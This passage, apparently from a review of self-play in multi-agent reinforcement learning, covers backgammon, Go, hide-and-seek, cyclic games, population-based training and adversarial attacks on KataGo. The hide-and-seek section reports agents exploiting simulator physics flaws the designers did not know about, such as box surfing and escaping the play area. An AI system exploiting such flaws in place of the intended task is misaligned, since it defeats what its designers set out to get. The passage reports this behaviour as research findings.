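Against a kicker who shoots left 80% of the time, the slope is +1.2 and the keeper learns to dive left more often. Once the kicker has learned to shoot left only 20% of the time, the slope is −1.2 and the same keeper has to learn to dive right more often. With so little to learn, this pair may just cycle through the same strategies. *Automatic Curricula in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graepel, 2020) describes the behaviour of other learners in general as posing "ever evolving tasks".

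### Exploration by exploitation

Reinforcement learning normally relies on random actions to discover better ones, and these random actions reduce reward in the short run. A learner among other learners can avoid this loss through what Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation". A goalkeeper, for example, starts diving to the right because diving left has stopped working, and needs no separate incentive to experiment.

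The idea matters most in games where a strategy takes skill to carry out. Leibo and colleagues distinguish choosing a strategy, such as barricading a door, from implementing it through a long sequence of small movements. When an opponent changes strategy, the learner has to find a new strategy in response and a way to carry it out. An agent can get stuck in a mediocre habit when every small change looks worse. It can escape if the opponent's new strategy makes the habit less effective.

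This works only if the agent already has some chance of finding the better answer. Designers have also added randomness to training. AlphaGo Zero chose the first 30 moves of each training game partly at random, and random noise made up a quarter of the weight in its initial guesses about where to move. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents on a four-player card game and found that they soon played their top-ranked move more than 90% of the time, even when the choice was unclear. A moderate bonus for unpredictable play raised the win rate against the toughest scripted opponent from 37.1% to 43.5%, while a bonus twice as large raised it only to 39.7%. Changing opponents evidently did not provide all the exploration these agents needed, though each figure comes from a single training run.

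### Why evenly matched opponents teach most

Suppose that a win earns 1 and a loss 0, and that the agent wins with probability p. Its average reward is p, and the variance of the reward is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance matters because the algorithm learns by comparing results. If the agent loses every game or wins every game, its good and bad moves all lead to the same reward, and the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

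In the simplest case, a single decision determines the result, and the agent chooses correctly with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the only number training can change. The slope of p with respect to θ is then p(1 − p), which exactly equals the variance of the result. A small change in θ therefore raises the win rate most when the agent wins half its games.

Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure strength, turn a difference in strength into a probability. If the opponent's rating is D points higher, the agent's expected score is p = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)). Leaving draws aside, this gives:

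| Opponent's lead in Elo points | Chance of winning, p | Variance, p(1 − p) | Chance that eight games all end the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.083 | 47% |
| about 800 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 92% |

The last column uses the formula p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. At p = 0.01, the agent wins once in 100 games on average, and more than a third of 100-game batches contain no wins. An agent that wins 99% of its games has the same problem, since it gets almost no evidence of what it still does wrong.

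Most tests of this reasoning have used tasks instead of opponents. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) studied methods for choosing which mazes and similar problems an agent trains on. Several popular methods are meant to pick the problems on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, but in a robot navigation task they tended to favour problems the agent could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues instead tested the agent on thousands of random problems, kept those with the highest p(1 − p), and trained it on a mixture of these and new random problems. This did better than the existing methods in four test domains.

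Developers who train language models on mathematics questions use the same rule. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), a target success rate of 50% gave the best results of the targets tried. Unlike self-play in a symmetric game, this approach requires developers to estimate p for every question. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) warns that a predicted success rate near one half need not mean a true rate near one half. For example, the predictor may have grouped questions the model always solves with questions it never solves.

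Agents that train separately may not be evenly matched. Bansal and colleagues found that when each of two agents always played the other's newest version, one pulled ahead early in training and the other never recovered. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable.

The variance of the outcome is also an incomplete measure of how much an agent can learn from a game. Two agents tossing a coin have the maximum variance of 0.25 and nothing to learn, and part of the variance in any card or dice game is also luck. Nor does variance indicate what an agent can learn. If an agent and its copy share a blind spot, their games can stay perfectly even without exposing it.

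Patwa's card game illustrates the difference between variance and variety. Four equal players each win 25% of the time, for a variance of about 0.19. An agent that trained only against the toughest scripted opponent was winning 37.8% of its games against it by the end, for a variance of about 0.24. By this measure, the scripted opponent should have been the better training opponent by then. Yet an agent that trained against its current self won 43.5% of its games against that same scripted opponent. Patwa attributes this to the scripted player repeatedly steering the game into a narrow range of positions. An agent that trained against older copies of itself won 40.6%, but with 1,000 games per test, the difference from 43.5% could be chance.

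The simple formula p(1 − p) also applies less generally than it seems to. According to *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), the proof that the highest p(1 − p) brings the greatest expected improvement relies on a very simplified setting. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a learning speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) for one common algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The best p is still one half, but a poor match slows learning more. At a 400-point gap, learning would run at 19% of its top speed instead of 33%. If the reward is sometimes wrong, the best p can move away from one half. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) treats variance as a practical substitute for more direct measures, such as how strongly a task would change the network. An even match is therefore likely to provide a useful signal, but isn't guaranteed to.

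### From backgammon to wrestling

Backgammon gave self-play its first great success. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that looked at every legal move, estimated the outcome of each resulting position and chose the best one for whichever side was to play. After each move, the algorithm brought its earlier estimates closer to its latest one:

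Δw = α(Y_{t+1} − Y_t) · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y_k, summing over moves k = 1 to t

Y_t is the estimate after move t, w is the network's weights, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇Y_k measures how a change in w would alter an earlier estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

The network started with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own, and it learned subtler ideas after tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. To improve play further, Tesauro added features that people had designed for Neurogammon,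 and later a short search ahead. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Experts changed how they play several opening rolls after studying the program's analysis.

Tesauro thought the dice helped a great deal. They exposed the network to a wide variety of positions and, together with the forward movement of the pieces, ensured that even random games ended. Without dice, he warned, a self-playing program might explore only a small part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. He expected games such as chess and Go to need another source of randomness, like the noise DeepMind later added to AlphaGo Zero.

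AlphaGo Zero also had a second teacher besides its opponent. Before each move, it searched through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually led it to a much better move than the network's first guess. Training then minimised this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the result z with the network's prediction v. The second is small when the network's move probabilities p_a match the search's probabilities π_a, and the third keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The network thus learned from the search on every move as well as from winning and losing. Better networks made the search stronger, and according to Google DeepMind (2017), the quality of the games rose with each round.

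Three hours into training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. At 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive, and at 70 hours it fought several complicated battles at once. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that people learn early, only much later in training. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitator was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours.

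*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* extended the method to other games, with a separate network for each. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. These results are strong evidence that self-play can replace human examples in a game with exact rules, but weaker evidence about the effect of opponents alone, because the programs also relied heavily on search. After a longer, 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

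Bansal and colleagues trained simulated agents to compete using only reinforcement learning. In the sumo ring, humanoids developed a stable fighting stance and learned to knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. In the penalty-kick game, kickers learned to feint left and right before shooting.

To check where these skills came from, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents that received the hand-written movement reward throughout training, as well as the reward for winning. The wrestlers learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of shooting. Agents whose movement reward had faded out beat them by a clear margin, so most of the fighting skill comes from the competition rather than the movement reward.

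Self-play needed some help in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, although they say it provides "a perfect curriculum". Besides the early movement reward, they had to control how much the starting positions varied. If the positions of the ball and players varied widely from the beginning of training, agents never learned to kick, and if the positions were fixed, agents learned to kick only from those positions. The researchers solved this by starting with a little variation and gradually adding more.

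### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues provides the most detailed record of an autocurriculum. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps, and three to nine boxes, at least three of them long. Agents can move, grab the nearest object, or lock an object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. They see other agents and objects only if these are within a 135-degree cone and nothing blocks the view, but range sensors let them detect surfaces all around.

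A game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. During the first 40%, the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns a reward. After that, each hider receives +1 per step if the whole team is hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers receive the opposite. Any agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10. Agents receive no reward specifically for using boxes or ramps, or for building.

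The agents went through six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Total episodes when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Seekers chase and hiders run away | early in training |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | about 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the fort | about 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | about 110 million |
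| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | about 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | later |

Each new strategy created a new problem. Seekers had no use for ramps until hiders built forts, and hiders had no reason to lock the ramps away until seekers climbed them. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage and were surprised when two more followed.

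Researchers could not have identified these stages from the rewards alone. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned surf defence, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. A rating such as Elo can show that agents are beating their older versions, but not whether they have a new skill or are using an old one better. Baker and colleagues therefore also measured how far boxes and ramps moved and counted how many ended up locked. These measurements suggest that hiders divided some of the labour, since teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

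#### What the progress depended on

In a separate measurement, the standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the sum of the rounded figures for each stage. Training took 34 hours with a network of 1.6 million parameters and batches of 64,000 short sequences of play. Halving the batch size slowed training but required only slightly more episodes. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, OpenAI's agents never reached ramp defence in the episodes allotted. A smaller experiment can therefore miss part of the curriculum that a competitive game contains.

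The training algorithm also used information about the whole world, including objects hidden from the agents, to estimate future rewards. Without this information, agents trained with the same computing budget never got past ramp use.

The variety of the world also mattered. With random walls and rooms, all six stages appeared even in games of one hider against one seeker with seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without walls, teams of varying size reached only four stages and single opponents only two, and hiders often used boxes as movable shields. Learning could take much longer when each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team. These results support the earlier conclusion of Suarez and colleagues that competition magnifies the opportunities a world provides. Every version had the same kind of opponents and reward, but they produced fewer problems when the agents had less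 to build with.

#### Curiosity as an alternative

Baker and colleagues compared competition with another way to train agents without listing tasks, curiosity-style rewards, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In one version, the agent received 0.1/√N each time it reached a situation it had already reached N times. When the situation included only the boxes' positions, the agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes into new places. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything a hide-and-seek agent could observe, the agent moved boxes much less. Another method, which rewards an agent when a network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network, did slightly better with full observations.

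A curious agent can keep finding novelty in a detailed world without doing anything useful, because even a slight turn of a box is new. Someone therefore has to choose which kinds of novelty should count. In hide-and-seek, the seeker makes some box positions matter more than others. The hide-and-seek agents built shelters, while the curious agents moved things about without an obvious purpose. But the comparison measured how far agents and boxes moved, which is only a rough sign of skill. The stronger claim, that competition leads to more "human-relevant" behaviour, is based partly on the researchers' impressions of that behaviour. When they tested the agents on other tasks, the advantage of hide-and-seek was mixed and modest.

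#### Flaws, surprises and limits

Box surfing was possible because the simulation let agents propel themselves even when they were off the ground. An agent could stand on a box, grip it and move it across the floor. Some hiders escaped from the play area behind a shield of boxes, and some agents exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the project that the researchers did not know their environment supported some of these strategies.

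The last two of the six stages thus arose from a flaw. The agents' discovery of it is good evidence that competing agents search a world thoroughly, and it made the autocurriculum longer. But skills that exploit the flaw are of little use in worlds without it, which is a problem if the aim is to learn about the physical world. Designers who fix such flaws may also remove the stages that depend on them.

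Changing the rules produced other strategies that nobody had planned. In one variant, seekers had to collect food and hiders had to protect it. After about 70 billion time steps, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance and then closed the trap. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. In another variant, where food reappeared at random places, hiders built a fort around the feeding area if it was small enough. When the feeding area was a quarter as wide as the play area, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

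These variants suggest that the main result did not depend on one set of rules, but they do not show that progress would continue under any of them. Even in the original game, about 270 million episodes passed between ramp defence and box surfing with no new stage in between. That was more than two thirds of the training up to box surfing. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the range of strategies in their environment is "inherently bounded" and that agents will probably not go beyond the six stages. They made the environment public so that others could extend it.

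## Why competition can go in circles, and how opponents are chosen to prevent it

Self-play trains an agent to beat the opponent it has just met. In some games this also makes the agent stronger against everyone else, and in others it leads the agent round in a circle. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Suppose the first version of an agent always plays rock, and each later version learns the *best response* to the one before it, meaning the policy that scores highest against it. With +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, training goes like this:

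| Version | Move | Score against previous version | Score against version 1 | Average score against all three moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Paper | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Agents trained to beat their previous versions can go in circles when their strategies are *intransitive*, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first, and average performance never rises.

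Elo ratings can hide the problem. In a milder game with three styles of play, suppose each new version switches to the style that wins 75% of its games against the last one. A 75% chance of winning corresponds to an Elo lead of 400 · log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or about 191 points. If a developer rates each version by its games against the previous one, version 31 will have a rating about 5,700 points above version 1, although the two play identically. If the three styles instead play one another equally often, they end up with equal ratings, which imply that every match is even when the true odds are three to one. No other ratings would work, because each style would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible in a loop.

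An agent can become easier to beat while beating each version it replaces. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a "disc game" in which every agent is a point in a disc, and agent v scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against agent w. The agent at the centre draws with everyone. If an agent at any other point w moves in the direction (w₂, −w₁), at right angles to the line from the centre, it beats a copy of itself left at w. With a step size of η, it wins by η(w₁² + w₂²) but ends up slightly further from the centre, where other agents can beat it by more.

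*Exploitability* is the most an opponent can win against a given policy. In a disc of radius 1, it equals the agent's distance from the centre. Self-play makes the agent spiral outwards, so it becomes more exploitable even though it beats its previous version at every step. When it reaches the edge, it circles there at maximum exploitability.

### Splitting a game into skill and style

Few games are purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, which ratings can describe, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. Let φ(i, j) be agent i's average score against agent j. For n agents, the split is:

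f(i) = (1/n) Σⱼ φ(i, j)

φ(i, j) = [f(i) − f(j)] + c(i, j)

The rating f(i) is the agent's average score against the whole set, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part c(i, j) is what remains of agent i's score against agent j after subtracting the difference in their ratings, f(i) − f(j). Each agent's cyclic scores add up to zero, so an advantage over some opponents always comes with an equal disadvantage against others.

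Here is an example with three agents, in which a score of +0.4 means winning 70% of games:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

Subtracting the differences in ratings leaves the cyclic part:

| Match | Actual score | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
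| A against B | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B against C | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| C against A | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Based on the ratings, A should win 60% of its games against C, but it wins only 45%. The squares of the rating part and the cyclic part add up to the square of the whole (0.06 + 0.27 = 0.33), so ratings account for just 18% of the variation in results. A quick test for a cyclic part is to add the scores around the loop. Differences in ratings would cancel to zero, but here the scores add up to 0.9. Elo uses the logarithm of the odds of winning instead of the average score, but it also sets the cyclic part to zero.

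The split depends on which agents are in the set. Adding a second copy of C would raise B's rating to +0.1 and lower A's to +0.05, so B would overtake A even though neither had learned anything. The set may also be incomplete. A researcher who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock was worse. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that any agent that looks inferior may belong to a cycle whose other members have not yet appeared.

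### Forgetting, disengagement and mediocre stable states

By the 1990s, researchers who evolved programs against one another knew that cycles and several other problems could stall an arms race.

Rock-paper-scissors cycles because no move beats both of the others, but training can also cycle because the learner *forgets*. A chess program could know the answers to two different openings, but if its opponents stop playing one of them, further training may overwrite the answer. Leibo and colleagues point out that long-extinct strategies can then return, so training can go in circles even when a single policy could have handled every strategy. Some forgetting is harmless, as when AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences known to human experts and later dropped some of them in favour of new variations.

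*Disengagement* happens when one side wins every game, so neither side gets a learning signal. Bansal and colleagues trained agents against older versions of their opponents to avoid this.

A third failure, which Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack named *mediocre stable states* in 1998, occurs when the two sides settle into a balance that looks like a well-matched contest but produces no further progress. Learning stops because no small change helps, but exploitability is still high because some larger change would beat the current copy. Tesauro's warning about self-play without dice concerned this kind of danger. The training score cannot reveal the problem because it is zero for any two equal players, whether they are mediocre or perfect.

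### Choosing opponents from a population

The usual remedy is to keep a *population*, a set of different agents that train together or serve as opponents. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the next opponent.

#### Pools of past opponents

The simplest method saves a copy of the agent at regular intervals and draws opponents from the saved copies. This keeps old strategies in the training data, so the agent is less likely to forget how to counter them. Drawing uniformly wastes many games on opponents the agent already beats easily. *PoolFlip* (2025), which trains a defender for a simulated computer-security contest, therefore tests the defender against every attacker in the pool after each round and draws the harder ones more often. The pool starts with hand-written attackers, and one version of the experiment also trains new attackers and adds them to the pool.

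Developers can also choose the pool by rating. Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* for agents that decide when a racing car should change tyres and how to use its fuel and battery. Ratings can be a poor guide if the game has a large cyclic part. In the example above, a pool of the two highest-rated agents would leave out C, the only agent that beats A.

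A pool of saved copies needs little beyond storage and a sampling rule, but it offers no general guarantee. It prepares the agent for strategies that have already appeared, and if all the copies share a blind spot, the pool has it too.

#### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, trains each new version to be the best response to the average of all earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and switches moves whenever two are equally good plays one rock, two papers, three scissors, three rocks, three papers and so on. The newest version still cycles, but the mixture of all versions approaches one third of each move. After n versions, a best response to this mixture wins an average of 1/n points per game, or 0.01 points after 100 versions.

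In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the mixture converges to an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. This guarantee doesn't cover the latest version, which may always play rock and so lose every game to paper. To use the mixture, a developer has to keep all the versions and pick one at random for each game, or train a network to imitate their average. Convergence also requires accurate best responses and can be slow in large games.

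#### Policy-space response oracles

An average over all past versions gives a lot of weight to early, weak ones. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a method that sets the weights by solving a smaller game between the agents found so far. An "oracle" here is a training run that returns a best response, or something close to one.

1. Play every agent in the population against every other and record the average scores in a table.
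2. Calculate an equilibrium of this table, a mixture of agents that no agent in the population beats.
3. Train a new agent to be the best response to that mixture.
4. Add the new agent to the population and start again. Stop when training cannot find an agent that beats the mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, this method adds paper and then scissors, finds the mixture of one third each, and stops. In the example with A, B and C, the equilibrium uses A and C four ninths of the time each and B one ninth. C has the lowest rating but gets as much weight as A because it is the only one that beats A.

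*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) states that, with exact best responses, the procedure reaches an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in finitely many rounds. This is because each round either adds a policy that the population lacked or ends the process, and a finite game has finitely many policies. But the number of policies, and so the possible number of rounds, can be huge. Noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 deterministic strategies that behave differently, as Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues note in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020). For a related algorithm, *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) derives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T learning steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. This result also assumes a finite set of policies.

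Exact best responses are the harder requirement. Reinforcement learning only approximates them, and *DiffFP* (2025) notes that a limited budget forces developers to cut each training run short, which fills the population with under-trained agents. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) shows what can go wrong by splitting exploitability into two parts:

exploitability in the full game = exploitability within the population + δ₁ + δ₂

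Here δ₁ is how much more the first player could win by using the best policy in the whole game instead of the best in the population, and δ₂ is the same for the second player. The table of scores shows only the part within the population. If the oracle misses a winning strategy, PSRO can stop with a mixture that looks perfect but loses badly to a strategy outside the population.

PSRO is limited as a method for open-ended learning because its task is complete once it finds an equilibrium, even if the game still contains many strategies worth learning. Balduzzi and colleagues give the extreme example of adding to any game a move that forces a draw, which makes the equilibrium trivial to find while the rest of the game remains unexplored. Their alternative trains each agent that has weight in the equilibrium only against the agents it already beats or ties with. An agent that plays like rock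 gets better at beating scissors and doesn't train against paper, so the styles move further apart. If it trained mainly against paper, it would become more like scissors, and the population would lose variety.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested their new method on two games with strong cycles. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas, and the player with more coins in an area wins it. For the same number of training runs, the new method's populations outperformed those from PSRO and from training against the average, and the final agent from self-play did worst. However, a population of every agent that self-play had produced slightly outperformed the two older methods in Blotto, so keeping old agents may provide much of the benefit. The new method can also fail by collecting specialists that each have only one strategy, effective against one opponent.

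#### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar (2019) used a *league*, in which agents have different jobs:

- Main agents train against their current selves and against saved copies of everyone in the league, and they meet the opponents they struggle with more often.
- Main exploiters train against the current main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters train against the whole league to find weaknesses that its members share.

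The league saves copies of all three as future opponents. An exploiter does not need to play StarCraft well in general. If it discovers a rush attack that the main agents cannot stop, they have to learn to stop it, even if the attack would fail against any competent human. Exploiters can restart from a network trained to imitate human players, which helps them search for new strategies instead of becoming like the main agents.

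The league replaces one exact best response with several approximate ones that have different targets. It is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and it depends on the exploiters finding important weaknesses. It also needs enough computation to train many agents at once, and AlphaStar relied on human games to make its agents competent at the start.

### Why a larger population may help

AlphaZero did very well by playing only its newest version, whereas AlphaStar trained against a league of agents. Czarnecki and colleagues explain the difference by picturing games as spinning tops. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle because there are many ways to be middling.

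In the simplest version, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and all cycles stay within a layer. Suppose each new agent must beat every member of the population before replacing one. If the population contains a whole layer, no strategy from that layer can qualify, since it would have to beat itself. The new agent must therefore come from a higher layer. Continued progress is guaranteed if the population is at least as large as the layer it starts from or, if it starts below the largest layer, at least as large as that layer.

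This may explain why AlphaZero could learn with such a small population. An agent that searches ahead, or that begins by imitating people, starts at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles of play to cover. In this account, AlphaStar's exploiters try to cover the styles at the current level so that the main agents have to rise above it.

Czarnecki and colleagues support the picture with a proof and experiments. The proof shows that extremely long cycles exist. Two Go players can each use half the board to send a coded message of about 1,000 bits through the order in which they place their stones. The players can use these messages to identify their strategies, then win or resign according to a list agreed in advance. Any pattern of wins and losses among 2^1000 strategies is therefore possible, including a single cycle that passes through all of them. Nobody would play such bizarre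 strategies, however, so the proof shows little about the shape beyond how wide the middle can be.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested for that shape using about 1,000 agents per game, mostly search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. It calculated the equilibrium, set aside the agents in it as the top group, and repeated this with the remaining agents. The groups were small at the top and bottom and large in the middle in games such as noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board.

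In simulations of learning, a population started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the *weakest* available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations went in circles, but those above a critical size, which varied by game, almost always reached the best strategies. A population of one was enough in a game that followed Elo ratings exactly, while no population was large enough to stop the cycling in the disc game.

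Developers can't use the theory to decide how many agents to train, because measuring the width of a layer requires exploring the entire game. Real games also don't divide neatly into layers, and the sampled agents came from a few kinds of search program, which may miss strategies that a learning agent would find. The shape is a feature of games that people enjoy, because players want to get better with practice. In Colonel Blotto, which mathematicians study but few people play for fun, the groups keep growing as skill increases. A simulated world in which agents compete to survive might resemble either kind of game.

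### Testing steady progress on Go

Go should be a favourable case for competition, because its rules are clear and self-play has taken programs far beyond human strength. If players fell into neat layers of skill, each beating all those below, a program at that level would lose only to a stronger one.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an *adversary* solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game and learned little, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

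Their first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. A rule against passing too early stopped this attack completely.

A second adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo simulated 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. With ten million continuations per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo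 still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary is terrible at Go in general and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. The adversary's 97.3% win rate puts KataGo's exploitability at about 0.95 or more, on a scale where a certain win counts as 1. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

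KataGo looks much stronger in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, as 강 reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But he received a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, against 20 seconds per move for KataGo, and still lost the first game heavily. By comparison, an expert who knew the trick could give KataGo a nine-stone head start and still win, though the versions of KataGo and the playing conditions differed.

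Strength against familiar opponents is therefore limited evidence of skill. KataGo's record shows that it handles the positions that arise when strong players try to play well, but provides almost no information about positions that such players avoid. Training also changed KataGo's weaknesses rather than just removing them. An attack developed against the latest version also worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but poorly against a much earlier one. An attack developed against that early version failed against both later ones.

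Wang and colleagues see a conflict with the spinning-top account, which predicts that cycles fade as skill rises. Their result could still fit that account if KataGo is far from perfect play. A perfect Go player would have no such weakness, so the game could still narrow at the top. In that case, a high rating against other programs doesn't show how close an agent is to perfect play, and developers cannot use it to decide that they no longer need a varied population.

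#### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, an adversary and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers used a *transformer*, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of KataGo's type of network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods.

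| Defence | Result against an earlier attack | Result against a new or retrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | No losses to the original adversary | Loses 56% of games |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Usually beats all earlier adversaries | Loses 42% to the final adversary |
| Transformer network | Loses 2.5% to the original adversary | Loses 78% |

The results in the last column are for defenders that examined 65,536 continuations per move. None of the defences stopped the attacks, although they made attacks require more computation. An adversary trained separately against the nine-round defender, using less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

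The nine-round contest was a small autocurriculum in which the defenders made progress without gaining much understanding of the attack. Each defender learned to beat the latest adversary in over 95% of games, given enough search, and had not forgotten how to beat the earlier ones. But every new adversary found another version of the ring attack, with small differences in the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Humans find all these versions about equally easy to handle. Some defenders looked safe only because their adversaries had got stuck during training, and the adversary from the ninth round beat every one of them.

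Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs, which cut the original attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the test used 24 fixed openings and an adversary that could not retrain against the new network, and the other defences could also handle an unchanging attack.

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play itself, because an opponent with the same strength and approach gives an agent little reason to explore. KataGo's developer gives a more specific explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of their work. Ring-shaped groups rarely occur in self-play, so the network has too few examples to learn how they work, and what it learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over. There are also so many kinds of ring that an adversary needs to find only one or two that the network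 misjudges.

The obvious next step is to use more varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO for this but did not test it. PSRO would have to find the ring attack before it could train KataGo to resist it, and that attack went unnoticed through years of self-play and public use until researchers trained an agent specifically to look for weaknesses. In Tseng and colleagues' nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation, MADRID, which searches for situations an agent handles badly and does not train an adversary.

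## Artificial worlds where survival is the only test

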